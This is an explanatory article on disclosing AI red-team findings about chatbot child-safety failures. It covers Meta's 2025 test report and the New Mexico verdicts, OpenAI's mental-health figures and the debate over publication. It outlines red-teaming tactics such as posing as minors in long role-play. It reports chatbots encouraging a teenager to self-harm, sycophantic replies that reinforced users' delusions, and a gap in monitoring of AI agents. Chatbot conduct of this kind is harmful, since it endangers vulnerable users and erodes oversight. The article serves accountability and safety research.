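# Disclosure of AI red-team findings to regulators, parents and the public

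## What red-team findings are and how they reach outsiders

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful output or behave harmfully. Companies that make AI chatbots do it before they release a product and usually continue afterwards. A tester might pose as a thirteen-year-old, or as someone thinking about suicide, to see whether the chatbot follows the company's rules. A red-team finding is the result of such a test, along with the method, the number of attempts, the severity of the failures and any repair. Most findings stay inside the company, although regulators, parents and the public have reasons to want them. Some of the companies' reasons for withholding them are better than others.

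### The Meta report

In 2025 Meta ran a red-team test on a chatbot product. According to its internal report of 6 June 2025, the chatbot broke the rule being tested in 66.8% of attempts involving child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those involving sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those involving suicide and self-harm. Outsiders learned of the report in February 2026, when Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified as an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms.

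Meta and McCoy disagree about what the document describes. Meta says that the test is why it never launched the product, and that red teaming does not show what users experience. McCoy read the document as describing a product already deployed. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reported that McCoy testified on 16 February, based on Meta's internal documents, that the company had released its Reels video feature and its chatbot features without proper testing. People following the news could have seen either version. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) gives Meta's. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a one-sentence notice from McCoy's engineering school, NYU Tandon, reports that Meta's chatbots break content policies up to 67% of the time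 and does not mention a cancelled launch.

If Meta is right, the safety process worked, because testers found a serious defect and the company kept the product off the market. If McCoy is right, Meta knew that its chatbot failed two of every three test attempts on child sexual exploitation while teenagers could use it on their phones. The percentages are the same in both accounts, so a reader can't use them to determine which is true. The reader would also need the product's name and version, the date Meta released or cancelled it, and some record of what the engineers changed.

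The trial did not settle the matter. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023, a year and a half before the test, and the case was mostly about strangers reaching children on Facebook and Instagram, features that kept teenagers scrolling, and what Meta had told people about both. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to AP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

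The jurors counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Their instructions, which appear in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), told them to work out how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because they lacked proper information about the risks, or would have stayed away if they had had it. The size of the penalty was therefore based, in effect, on how many young people inadequate disclosure had affected.

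A second phase, without a jury, ended on 6 August 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, which under New Mexico law means an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention, screening and treatment. In *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, the state put the total at $942 million.

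In the 68-page order from the First Judicial District Court, Judge Biedscheid never mentioned the red-team report and wrote little about chatbots, but the reasoning weakens one half of Meta's defence. Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers and others did not use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid replied that malicious or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". On that view, a tester who plays a manipulative or reckless user is imitating a kind of user who exists. The reasoning does not show how many such users there are, so Meta's point about that still stands. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor.

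The safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. It had not yet done so on 26 August, Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B* reported, though its lawyers had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to hold off collection in the meantime. (The $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won against Meta in October 2026 belongs to a different case, about user data and Cambridge Analytica, which Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, described.)

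### How a red-team exercise runs

A red team starts by choosing a harm and turning it into a rule that a reply can clearly break. "Never describe a method of suicide to a user who has expressed a wish to die, and always point that user to help" is closer to this than "Be careful about self-harm," which two graders would read differently. The team also has to decide who the imagined user is, because a flirtatious reply that the company permits for an adult becomes a serious failure once the user has mentioned being in eighth grade.

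Testers then hold conversations with the chatbot. Some consist of one blunt request. Others run for dozens of turns, since a safeguard that holds at the start of a chat may fail after an hour of role-play. Testers claim to be writing a novel, start a romance and mention age only later, or hint at a suicide plan without stating it. They normally run each conversation several times because the same chatbot can refuse a request in one run and comply in another, and each run counts as an attempt. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to make or possess in most places, even for testing, so testers working on that harm have to stop short of producing it.

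A person or another AI model then grades the replies, comparing each one with the rule and marking it pass or fail. If a team runs 200 conversations five times each and 300 of the 1,000 replies fail, the failure rate is 30%. A careful team also records severity, since a slightly too warm answer to a child and an explicit sexual scene each count as one failure. Many replies are hard to grade, such as one that gives the number of a crisis line and then answers the dangerous question anyway.

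After grading, engineers try to fix the failures the testers found. They might retrain the model on better answers, rewrite the instructions it receives before every chat, add a filter that blocks certain messages, or block minors from using the feature. Managers can also cancel the launch, as Meta says it did. The testers then rerun the old conversations and ought to add new ones, because a model can learn to pass the test it failed without improving much elsewhere. They should also check that the chatbot is still useful to a teenager who is sincerely asking for help. Rates measured before and after the repair may differ greatly, which is one reason a single undated rate is hard to use.

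People can do all of this by hand, and often do for subtle harms. A clinician who has worked with suicidal teenagers will think of approaches that a software engineer would miss, and will notice when a reply sounds kind but is bad. Manual testing is slow, though, and reading this material for a living is unpleasant. In automated testing, one AI model writes the attacks and another grades the answers, so a company can make many thousands of attempts and repeat them on every new version. But the attacking model may produce many variations on a few ideas, and a flaw in the grading model affects all the results. Most large developers use both manual and automated testing.

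Red teaming, however a team does it, tests how easily someone can make a system fail when they try. Finding out how often such failures happen among real users requires looking at real use, as Meta has done for Instagram. An internal presentation from August 2022, which the First Judicial District Court cited, put the share of weekly teenage users who showed signs of problematic use at 18.3%. That figure describes real users rather than testers posing as teenagers, but it can't show that Instagram caused the problematic use.

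To find out whether a product caused an effect, researchers have to study its users and estimate what would have happened without it. Zachary Ward, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, tried to do this with the state's survey of young people. He estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge accepted it.

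Those examples concern social media, but the distinction also applies to chatbots. A chatbot might fail a red-team test badly, but in a way that hardly any real user would provoke. It might also pass nearly every test and still do harm. Emotional dependence is the obvious worry, since a lonely fifteen-year-old can spend four hours a night with a chatbot whose replies individually break no rule.

### How findings get out

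The simplest route is for the company to publish the findings itself. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic issue a system card, a safety report released with a new model that usually includes some red-team results. The company chooses which tests to include and how much to say about them. A system card normally covers the model rather than the product a child uses, which adds its own persona, filters and age settings.

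A transparency report is a recurring public report that gives the same safety metrics each time so that readers can follow a trend, but regular publication does not guarantee that a company is disclosing the right information. Meta has for years published Community Standards Enforcement Reports about content on its platforms. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found them insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems". They therefore leave out any kind of abuse that the company's systems miss.

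Regulators can demand findings where the law gives them the power, and may agree to keep them confidential. Courts can also require companies to report. Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to report its rates of detecting new CSAM at least once a year to the state and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for CSAM reports. Meta must also file progress reports on every ordered measure twice a year, and these go into the public record of the case.

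The June 2025 red-team report came out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery can expose papers a company never meant outsiders to read. New Mexico's lawyers also had a June 2019 Meta document with the line "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". It is hard to imagine a company putting that sentence in a transparency report. But discovery is a poor way to warn people. It requires a lawsuit and takes years, and attorney-client privilege (the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence) may cover some of the most interesting documents. The documents that do become public are also the ones that one side's lawyers found useful. The test became public partly by luck, because the lawsuit was filed before the test took place.

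Outside evaluators can test a product themselves instead of waiting for documents. McCoy's research center at New York University has examined the child-safety tools that four major platforms advertise, according to NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), and lawyers in the New Mexico trial referred to the group's earlier study of Instagram. But outsiders can test only what a company has released, the company can close their accounts, and they depend on it for data about real use. Biedscheid, who seems to have seen this problem, ordered Meta to keep its research data library open and let university oversight boards, instead of Meta, decide which researchers qualify.

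Whistleblowers reveal what documents leave out, such as who read a finding and what they did next. Arturo Béjar, a co-author of that Instagram study, was a senior engineering director at Meta until 2015 and later a consultant on well-being at Instagram. He testified in New Mexico and again that August in a trial brought by a group of states. At the August trial, he said the company's culture made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed well-being and safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Other former employees have accused Meta of suppressing research on teenagers. One person's account is easier to challenge than a dated test result, and whistleblowers often lose their careers for speaking out.

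Internal documents sometimes reach the press as well. In 2025, Reuters reported on company documents showing that Meta's chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to KSL NewsRadio's story on the August ruling. The red-team report came up in court months later.

### What each audience could do with them

A regulator can order a repair, seek a penalty or keep a product away from children, and for each it needs the full finding: the test conversations, the number of attempts, the version, the severity, the fix and the retest. New Mexico's position after its victory over Meta shows why. Meta now has to prevent its chatbots from romancing minors, but Judge Biedscheid prescribed no test for checking that, and he refused the state's request for an independent child-safety monitor because he found the proposed role too vague. Someone will have to decide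 what counts as proof of compliance. A red-team result that includes its method would be an obvious candidate, but the order doesn't require Meta to supply one.

More documents do not always help a regulator. The commander of the state's unit on internet crimes against children testified that most of the abuse reports Meta sends it are "junk tips", and that officers need a warrant to open about 75% of them because no human at Meta has reviewed the contents. A state agency that received ten thousand unsorted chatbot transcripts could have similar trouble finding the useful ones.

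Parents have smaller decisions to make and less time to make them. They want to know whether their child can reach the product, whether the company has fixed the fault, which setting to change and what warning signs to look for. They can't learn any of this from a figure of 66.8%. The information also has to appear where parents will see it. The First Judicial District Court noted that Meta's home page had no direct link to the site holding its enforcement reports, and that app users had to go through a menu, a help page and a community guidelines button to reach it. The judge wrote that Meta's failure to provide accurate and accessible information had hindered parents, teachers and others from playing their protective roles. He ordered Meta to show users in New Mexico a banner with links to safety information, at least monthly for adults and at least weekly for under-18s.

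The public is a looser group of researchers, journalists, voters and the legislators who answer to them. They can compare companies, catch claims that don't match the evidence, and press for new laws. After the verdict, New Mexico's Department of Justice recommended that lawmakers consider a comprehensive bill on social media safety, Searchlight New Mexico reported. For these purposes, the public mainly needs every company to report the same measures every year. Most people don't need the exact wording of a successful attack, and a few would misuse it.

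Proposals for getting findings to these audiences fall roughly into three positions. Some people want companies to publish their red-team findings, so that nobody has to wait for a lawsuit to learn what a company already knew. Others would give findings only to recipients who can act on them, with enough context to interpret them, because failure rates mislead without context and detailed findings can help abusers. A third group doubts that anyone should rely on a company's account of its own product, and would put the effort into outside testing and binding duties instead.

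## The case for publishing findings to everyone

People with little else in common want AI companies to publish what they know about harm to users. They include two Princeton computer scientists, a conservative think tank, a former head of product safety at OpenAI and several former US consumer-protection officials. Some want red-team findings. Others want data on prevalence, meaning how often a kind of conversation or harm occurs in ordinary use, which red teams cannot measure. Most of the arguments for publication apply to both. The disclosure that advocates discuss most, which OpenAI made in October 2025, was mainly about prevalence.

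### What a parent can find out

About 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 say they use AI chatbots and 59% use ChatGPT, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. Their parents have to decide whether to allow chatbot use, often without knowing much about the products.

The parents of J.F., an autistic teenager in Texas, banned social media at home and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. But the App Store gave a 12+ rating to Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and J.F. downloaded it at 15 without telling them. His mother's lawsuit, which the America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* recounts, alleges that he stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and began lashing out. His parents searched his phone and cut his screen time. They discovered only months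 later that a chatbot had been encouraging him to injure himself and turning him against them.

The America First Policy Institute argues that parents can't choose chatbots well because nobody gives them the facts. They can check a film's rating before their child sees it, but chatbots have no equivalent. Trying the product doesn't help much, since a mother may have an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that behaves very differently with her son. The company can see what happens across all its users, so the institute wants it to report publicly every quarter what risks to children it has identified, what safeguards it has, and how well they work. The report would include how often the safeguards were triggered, how often they missed something, and what happened to minors specifically. Small developers would be exempt.

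Adam Raine's case shows why it matters how often a safeguard leads to action. Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April, but the company did nothing else with the flags. A description of the safeguard would have sounded reassuring, because the software did detect the danger, but a figure for how often detection led to any action would have been much less reassuring. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* points out that the public learned about the flags only because the family's lawyers obtained them.

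In that second brief, the America First Policy Institute also asks Congress to make developers of the most advanced models publish red-team results "that identify potential failure modes". The recommendation is a single line and doesn't specify how much of a successful attack a company should publish. The institute says parents could use the results to compare products. Courts could also compare a company's precautions with those its competitors had disclosed, a use the institute thinks "may matter even more". The arrangement appeals to people who dislike regulation, since no agency has to tell a company how to build a chatbot.

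J.F.'s story doesn't quite fit the argument from choice, though. His parents never chose Character.AI, so they would have had no reason to look up its quarterly report. A more accurate age rating might have helped them, but somebody else would have had to read the company's data to set it.

### Harms that outsiders can't see

A researcher can find an alarming post on a teenager's public social media account, but normally only the user and the company can read a chatbot conversation. In a 2023 proposal for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that the debate about AI's harms was "happening in a data vacuum". They answered "We don't know" to each of their own questions about wrong medical advice, defamation and child abuse images.

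They wanted AI companies to issue regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would:

- define the harm and explain how it detects it
- count how often users encountered it during the period
- where the output broke the company's terms of service, describe how it enforces them and whether enforcement works
- describe its other safeguards, such as filters, and assess whether they work.

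A company reporting on suicide would have to say what counts as a dangerous reply, how many such replies users received that quarter, and whether its filters reduced that number.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this is affordable because a company only needs a sample. If one conversation in a thousand involves the harm, a random sample of 100,000 should contain about a hundred, give or take twenty. Software can pick out the conversations on a sensitive topic, and people can judge what happened in them. People are still needed because if software could recognise every harmful reply, the company could block them all and would have nothing to report. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that covering medicine, law and the world's languages well would cost money, which they thought companies should pay. They also acknowledged that nobody can count what happens when people run an open model on their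 own computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is not really about red teaming, since they thought that laboratory testing can't show how people use a product. Meta made a similar point when it defended its 66.8% failure rate, arguing that the rate is a poor measure of users' experience. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the company should then publish figures that measure it.

Without such figures, researchers study whatever data they can get. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead, read over a million words of ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, who had become convinced by the chatbot that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. Adler concluded that what ChatGPT tells users is "probably worse than you think", Futurism reported. He may be right, but Brooks had realised that the discoveries were worthless and gave Adler permission to read the conversations. People who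 still believe their chatbot are less likely to volunteer. Researchers can also work with the company, as the MIT Media Lab did for OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), but only if the company agrees.

Some outsiders see a company's failures up close but can't talk about them. In 2023 OpenAI advertised for a paid network of outside red teamers and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Louisa Bartolo, Dominique Carlon and Noah Giansiracusa objected in an essay that Fast Company Middle East published as *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws*. They liked the network, because no internal team can think of everything. Microsoft's testers, for example, had missed the prompts that led its Bing chatbot to beg a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. But they objected that a company whose testers find something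 appalling can either fix it or ignore it and hope that few people notice. Ignoring it would be riskier if outside testers were free to speak.

The three accepted that there is a case for secrecy before release, but they wanted companies to publish all red teaming done on a product once it is out. Whether that rule would have covered the Meta report depends on whether and when the chatbot was released. Damon McCoy understood that it was already in use when Meta tested it in June 2025, in which case the company would have had to publish. Meta says it never launched the chatbot, in which case the report could have stayed private.

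### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. He offered little evidence that the problems were under control. By the next day the investor Mark Cuban had predicted that the plan would "backfire. Hard" with parents and schools (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*).

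OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated the share of its users who showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The last column of the table below applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had at the time, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* did that week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
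|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups in these figures overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The signs are also rare, which makes them hard to count. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Among a million people, the test will correctly flag 99 who are sick and wrongly flag 9,999 who are not. OpenAI made much the same point in a footnote but didn't report how often its own detector is wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether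 560,000 is too high or too low.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people are in distress anyway. Platformer cited an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

Adler wrote in the New York Times that if OpenAI really believed it was ready to bring back erotica, "it should prove it". His essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, can't be what prompted OpenAI to release its statistics, because it mentions that the company had shared them "this week". Adler may have pressed the company before then. OpenAI already had other reasons to publish, including the Raine lawsuit and a letter about chatbots and children from 44 state attorneys general.

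Adler had led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, when it discovered that a customer's role-playing game was generating sexual stories, some involving children. OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models. Adler worried less about sex than about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and he doubted that the company had solved that problem. In spring 2025 it had released, and then withdrawn, a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. It later admitted that it hadn't tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although Adler estimated that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. Users therefore had a reason to want more than the company's word. Adler asked for regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other safety data. He granted that such reports aren't perfect, and the New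 Mexico court's low opinion of Meta's reports supports that point.

Supporters of disclosure welcomed the numbers and quickly asked for more. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called the release good and hoped for updated data in six months or a year. In an essay for DT Next, Adler called it a small step that lacked the historical comparisons needed to show whether anything had improved. On 3 November, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wrote in a post for Georgetown Law (2025) that "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics do not suffice". They objected that OpenAI hadn't explained why it counted these conditions and not others, such as substance abuse, had described its method only loosely, and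 hadn't committed to updating the figures. They wanted consistent measures over time, a public log of incidents, and safety test results before each release.

The criticism about comparisons is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did estimate that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards than the August version had. It also published scores from deliberately difficult tests, which are a different kind of evidence. But it didn't say how common the bad replies had been in real use. Without that rate, readers can't work out how many suicidal users got a bad answer, because a 65% drop could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

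This missing rate probably matters more than a trend in the three headline figures. People bring their troubles to ChatGPT, so the share of users who mention suicide might stay at 0.15% even if every reply were excellent. It might rise if distressed people found the chatbot helpful or if OpenAI improved its detector. Attachment to ChatGPT is different because the product could plausibly cause it. But a reader checking Altman's claim would mainly want to know how ChatGPT responded to people in crisis before and after the changes.

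### What OpenAI has published since

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the three prevalence figures. *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) promised new ways of testing long conversations but gave no new estimates. By October the company counted 1.2 billion users, according to *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning has changed. If it hasn't, and all 1.2 billion use ChatGPT weekly, 1.8 million people show those signs each week.

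OpenAI had warned that its methods would develop and that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones. That is a real difficulty, but statistical agencies often handle it by running the old and new methods side by side for a while. OpenAI has also shown that it can produce a series of measurements. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) drew on Signals, a data project that tracks over time how often people use ChatGPT and for what.

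OpenAI can also count teenagers separately. In July it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Its first report on teen use, released on 7 October, found that teens spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teen took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Reuters' account of the report, in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), includes no figure for how many teens talked about suicide, showed signs of delusion or became attached to the chatbot.

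Even if the average is accurate, it is little comfort to parents, because it could include a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night. That teenager would be among the "fewer than 2%", and parents might reasonably want to know how many people are in that group, what they talk about, and whether anyone steps in.

### Would parents read any of this?

Most parents probably would not read a quarterly table of false-negative rates, and a parent who did might not know whether a rate of 4% was good.

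Supporters of publication answer that other people would read the findings and explain them to the public. The America First Policy Institute expects child-safety groups to turn technical results into guidance, as they do with movie ratings. Something similar happened with OpenAI's October 2025 figures, which the youth news outlet The Daily Aus explained in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*. The Australian Psychological Society republished the article on its own site. Published findings also let journalists catch a company contradicting itself. PolitiFact compared a warning in one of OpenAI's own reports, that users might form relationships with the AI and need other people less, with a 2025 press release in which the company promised that GPT-5 would feel like "chatting with a helpful friend". PolitiFact couldn't have made that comparison if OpenAI hadn't published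 the warning.

Rating bodies can publish blunt verdicts that parents and schools understand quickly. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the non-profit Common Sense Media, rated OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Education Week reported the verdict the same day in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026).

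This supports publication less than it seems to, because the raters relied on their own tests and not on anything OpenAI had published. Company data could help others check such a verdict. OpenAI disputed the tests, partly over whether alerts to parents had been switched on when the testers needed them, and it presumably has records of how many alerts it has sent to real parents and how late they were. Ratings can also be wrong, and J.F.'s parents relied on one. Having others read the findings on parents' behalf is therefore a good answer to the objection only if those readers have decent information and use it well.

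### Would publication only bring bad press?

OpenAI's disclosure drew some misleading coverage. Within days, the San Francisco television station ABC7 Bay Area ran *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The headline was fair, but the story said that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, which confused a score on a deliberately hard test with what happens to real users. OpenAI had warned readers not to do that. The following year Futurism wrote that the company had "admitted" that half a million users a week were showing signs of psychosis. OpenAI had volunteered the number, and had written "possible signs" of "psychosis or mania". Competitors that had published no such estimates gave the press no comparable figures to report.

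A manager at one of those competitors could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing. OpenAI may have reasoned similarly when it later chose statistics on study habits and break reminders, the sort of figures a company likes to see in the news, but nobody has shown that this is why it chose them. Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw the problem in their proposal for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They hoped that once people valued transparency, a company that stayed silent would suffer for it, but that hasn't obviously happened. Their fallback, a law requiring the reports, is a better answer because if every large company had to publish the same measures, the one that went first would no longer take all the criticism.

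The damage is also easy to overstate. In the year after the release, ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to a reported 1.2 billion users. It might have grown faster without the headlines, but they didn't drive most people away.

Publication is supposed to work partly through bad press. According to the America First Policy Institute, Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta deleted that passage only after journalists asked about it. A company that expects similar questions about its next set of figures has a reason to improve them first. Lawsuits are a more serious worry than headlines, since a grieving family could use the same figures to help show that the company knew about a danger and did too little. Supporters of publication count this legal risk as a benefit, though company lawyers are unlikely to agree.

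## The case for selective disclosure

Supporters of selective disclosure worry that full publication would penalize companies for testing thoroughly. Suppose two companies have similar chatbots. One has an intern type blunt requests for an afternoon and finds almost nothing wrong. The other hires clinicians and child-protection specialists, who spend weeks posing as lonely or suicidal teenagers and find hundreds of failures. If both companies publish a count, the careless one looks safer. After the bad press, managers at the careful company may hire fewer clinicians the next year.

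Supporters of selective disclosure would have companies publish findings only with enough context to interpret them, and give the full record only to people who can act on it. They also want companies to withhold some material because abusers could use it, because it is private or commercially valuable, or because the law forbids disclosing it. Most of these are good reasons, but they usually justify withholding much less than the whole finding.

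### What a high count means

The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains in detail why counts of harmful outputs can mislead. The group is an association of technology companies that work together against online child sexual exploitation. It points out that a rise in harmful outputs may mean that testers tried new scenarios, detected bad replies more reliably, or got better at finding problems. Counts are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests for what it considers its own greatest risks. Experts who test by hand generally aren't trying to produce a representative figure. The Tech Coalition warns that people who fixate on the total may "inadvertently discourage the very practices that make testing most effective". Some economists go further and argue that compulsory disclosure can reduce testing.

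The argument suits the group's members, because the failures in the news would be theirs. Even so, a figure without context can mislead, as the two incompatible accounts of Meta's 66.8% show.

But the Tech Coalition doesn't ask companies to hide their results. It says results mean most when readers also learn what the company tested, how and why, and what it changed afterwards. The company can also say if its method changed between reports, and all of this is more disclosure than a bare failure rate. In the example above, the careless company would have to reveal that its evidence came from one afternoon of testing by an intern, and its low count would stop looking impressive. The Tech Coalition also advises readers to treat missing context as a limit on what a result can support. That applies to flattering results too, so a company that reports few failures without describing its tests has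 shown very little.

The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, a guide for developers of AI models, is meant partly to make red-team figures easier to interpret. It extends a voluntary framework from 2022 and is intended to improve consistency "while preserving flexibility". Two companies could probably both follow it and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

Context doesn't always prevent misreading, as some of the coverage of OpenAI's October 2025 figures showed. A regulator with trained staff is less likely to misread a test score, which is a decent reason to give regulators more than the public gets, but a weaker reason to give the public nothing. A company that withholds its results because people might misunderstand them risks having someone else explain them first. Meta published no figure and no context, and the figure eventually came out without the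 context.

### Attacks that still work

A complete red-team record contains the messages that made the chatbot fail. Someone who wants sexual material about children, or a teenager looking for a method of suicide, could copy them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave misuse as one reason it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

Software security researchers have dealt with this problem for years. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, tells the maker about a flaw privately and allows 90 days for a repair. If the maker repairs it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update, and then publishes the technical details. These have often included code that demonstrates the flaw, which the researchers had deliberately weakened, according to The Record's *Google's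 Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021). Readers could therefore learn what had gone wrong without receiving code ready to use in an attack.

The deadline matters as much as the delay, because a company that promised to publish "after the repair" could avoid publishing by never finishing the repair. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw normally become public after 90 days even if the maker hasn't repaired it, although a maker that is nearly finished can ask for two more weeks. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the maker gets only seven days.

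In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of a disclosure policy that would suit parents well. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the maker and the product and give the date its 90-day deadline expires, but would not yet describe the flaw (Willis, 2025). A similar notice about a chatbot might say that testers had found a serious child-safety failure in a named product, and that the company had until 1 March to fix it. Parents could keep their children off the product in the meantime, and abusers would learn only that some weakness exists, which most of them already assume.

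AI evaluators have done something similar at least once. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than a day, and METR described it in its public report.

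Chatbots differ from ordinary software in one awkward way. An engineer can often close a software flaw completely, whereas a retrained chatbot may fail again when someone rewords the old request, and the same request may work on a competitor's chatbot that nobody has repaired. This is a reason to hold back the successful prompts for much longer than 30 days, perhaps permanently. The rest of the finding is much less dangerous. Suppose a company published this:

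> In March, testers posing as 13-year-olds held 400 long conversations with version 3 of our chatbot. In 60 of them, it continued a romantic scenario after the user had mentioned their age. After we retrained it in April, it did this 8 times in 400 new conversations.

That invented summary includes the method, the rate, the repair and the retest, and it would be almost useless to an abuser. A regulator could ask about the remaining eight. Without the prompts, researchers can't judge how hard the testers tried or repeat the test exactly, but the company could show the prompts to a few of them in confidence.

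### Private conversations

When an adult employee pretends to be a suicidal teenager, the transcript contains no one's private information. But the Tech Coalition also recommends watching for misuse after launch and adding the findings to later tests, so a test record might include messages in which a real fourteen-year-old wrote about wanting to die. Even with the name deleted, a classmate might still be able to identify the teenager if the messages mention a school, a brother's illness and a breakup in the same week.

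Protecting users' privacy is a strong reason not to publish transcripts of real use. A company that wants to illustrate a failure can write its own example instead. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals, though, because they seldom identify anyone. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning came from real conversations, and no reader could trace them back to a person. Totals for very small groups still need care, since a count of one in a language with few speakers may identify someone.

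Regulators and researchers sometimes need the real messages, for example to check whether a company's software is recognising distress. Charnock and colleagues note that finding and removing personal data before an outside review takes staff time and can slow the review down. However, the company does this work once for each review, and it doesn't affect what the public can read.

### Trade secrets

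AI companies also have commercial secrets. Anthropic gives information about training and computing power as examples. A test of how a chatbot treats children involves fewer of these secrets, but it may touch on the hidden instructions the chatbot receives before each chat, the settings of a filter, or the data engineers used for retraining. A company can say that it retrained a model on replies written by clinicians without disclosing the replies.

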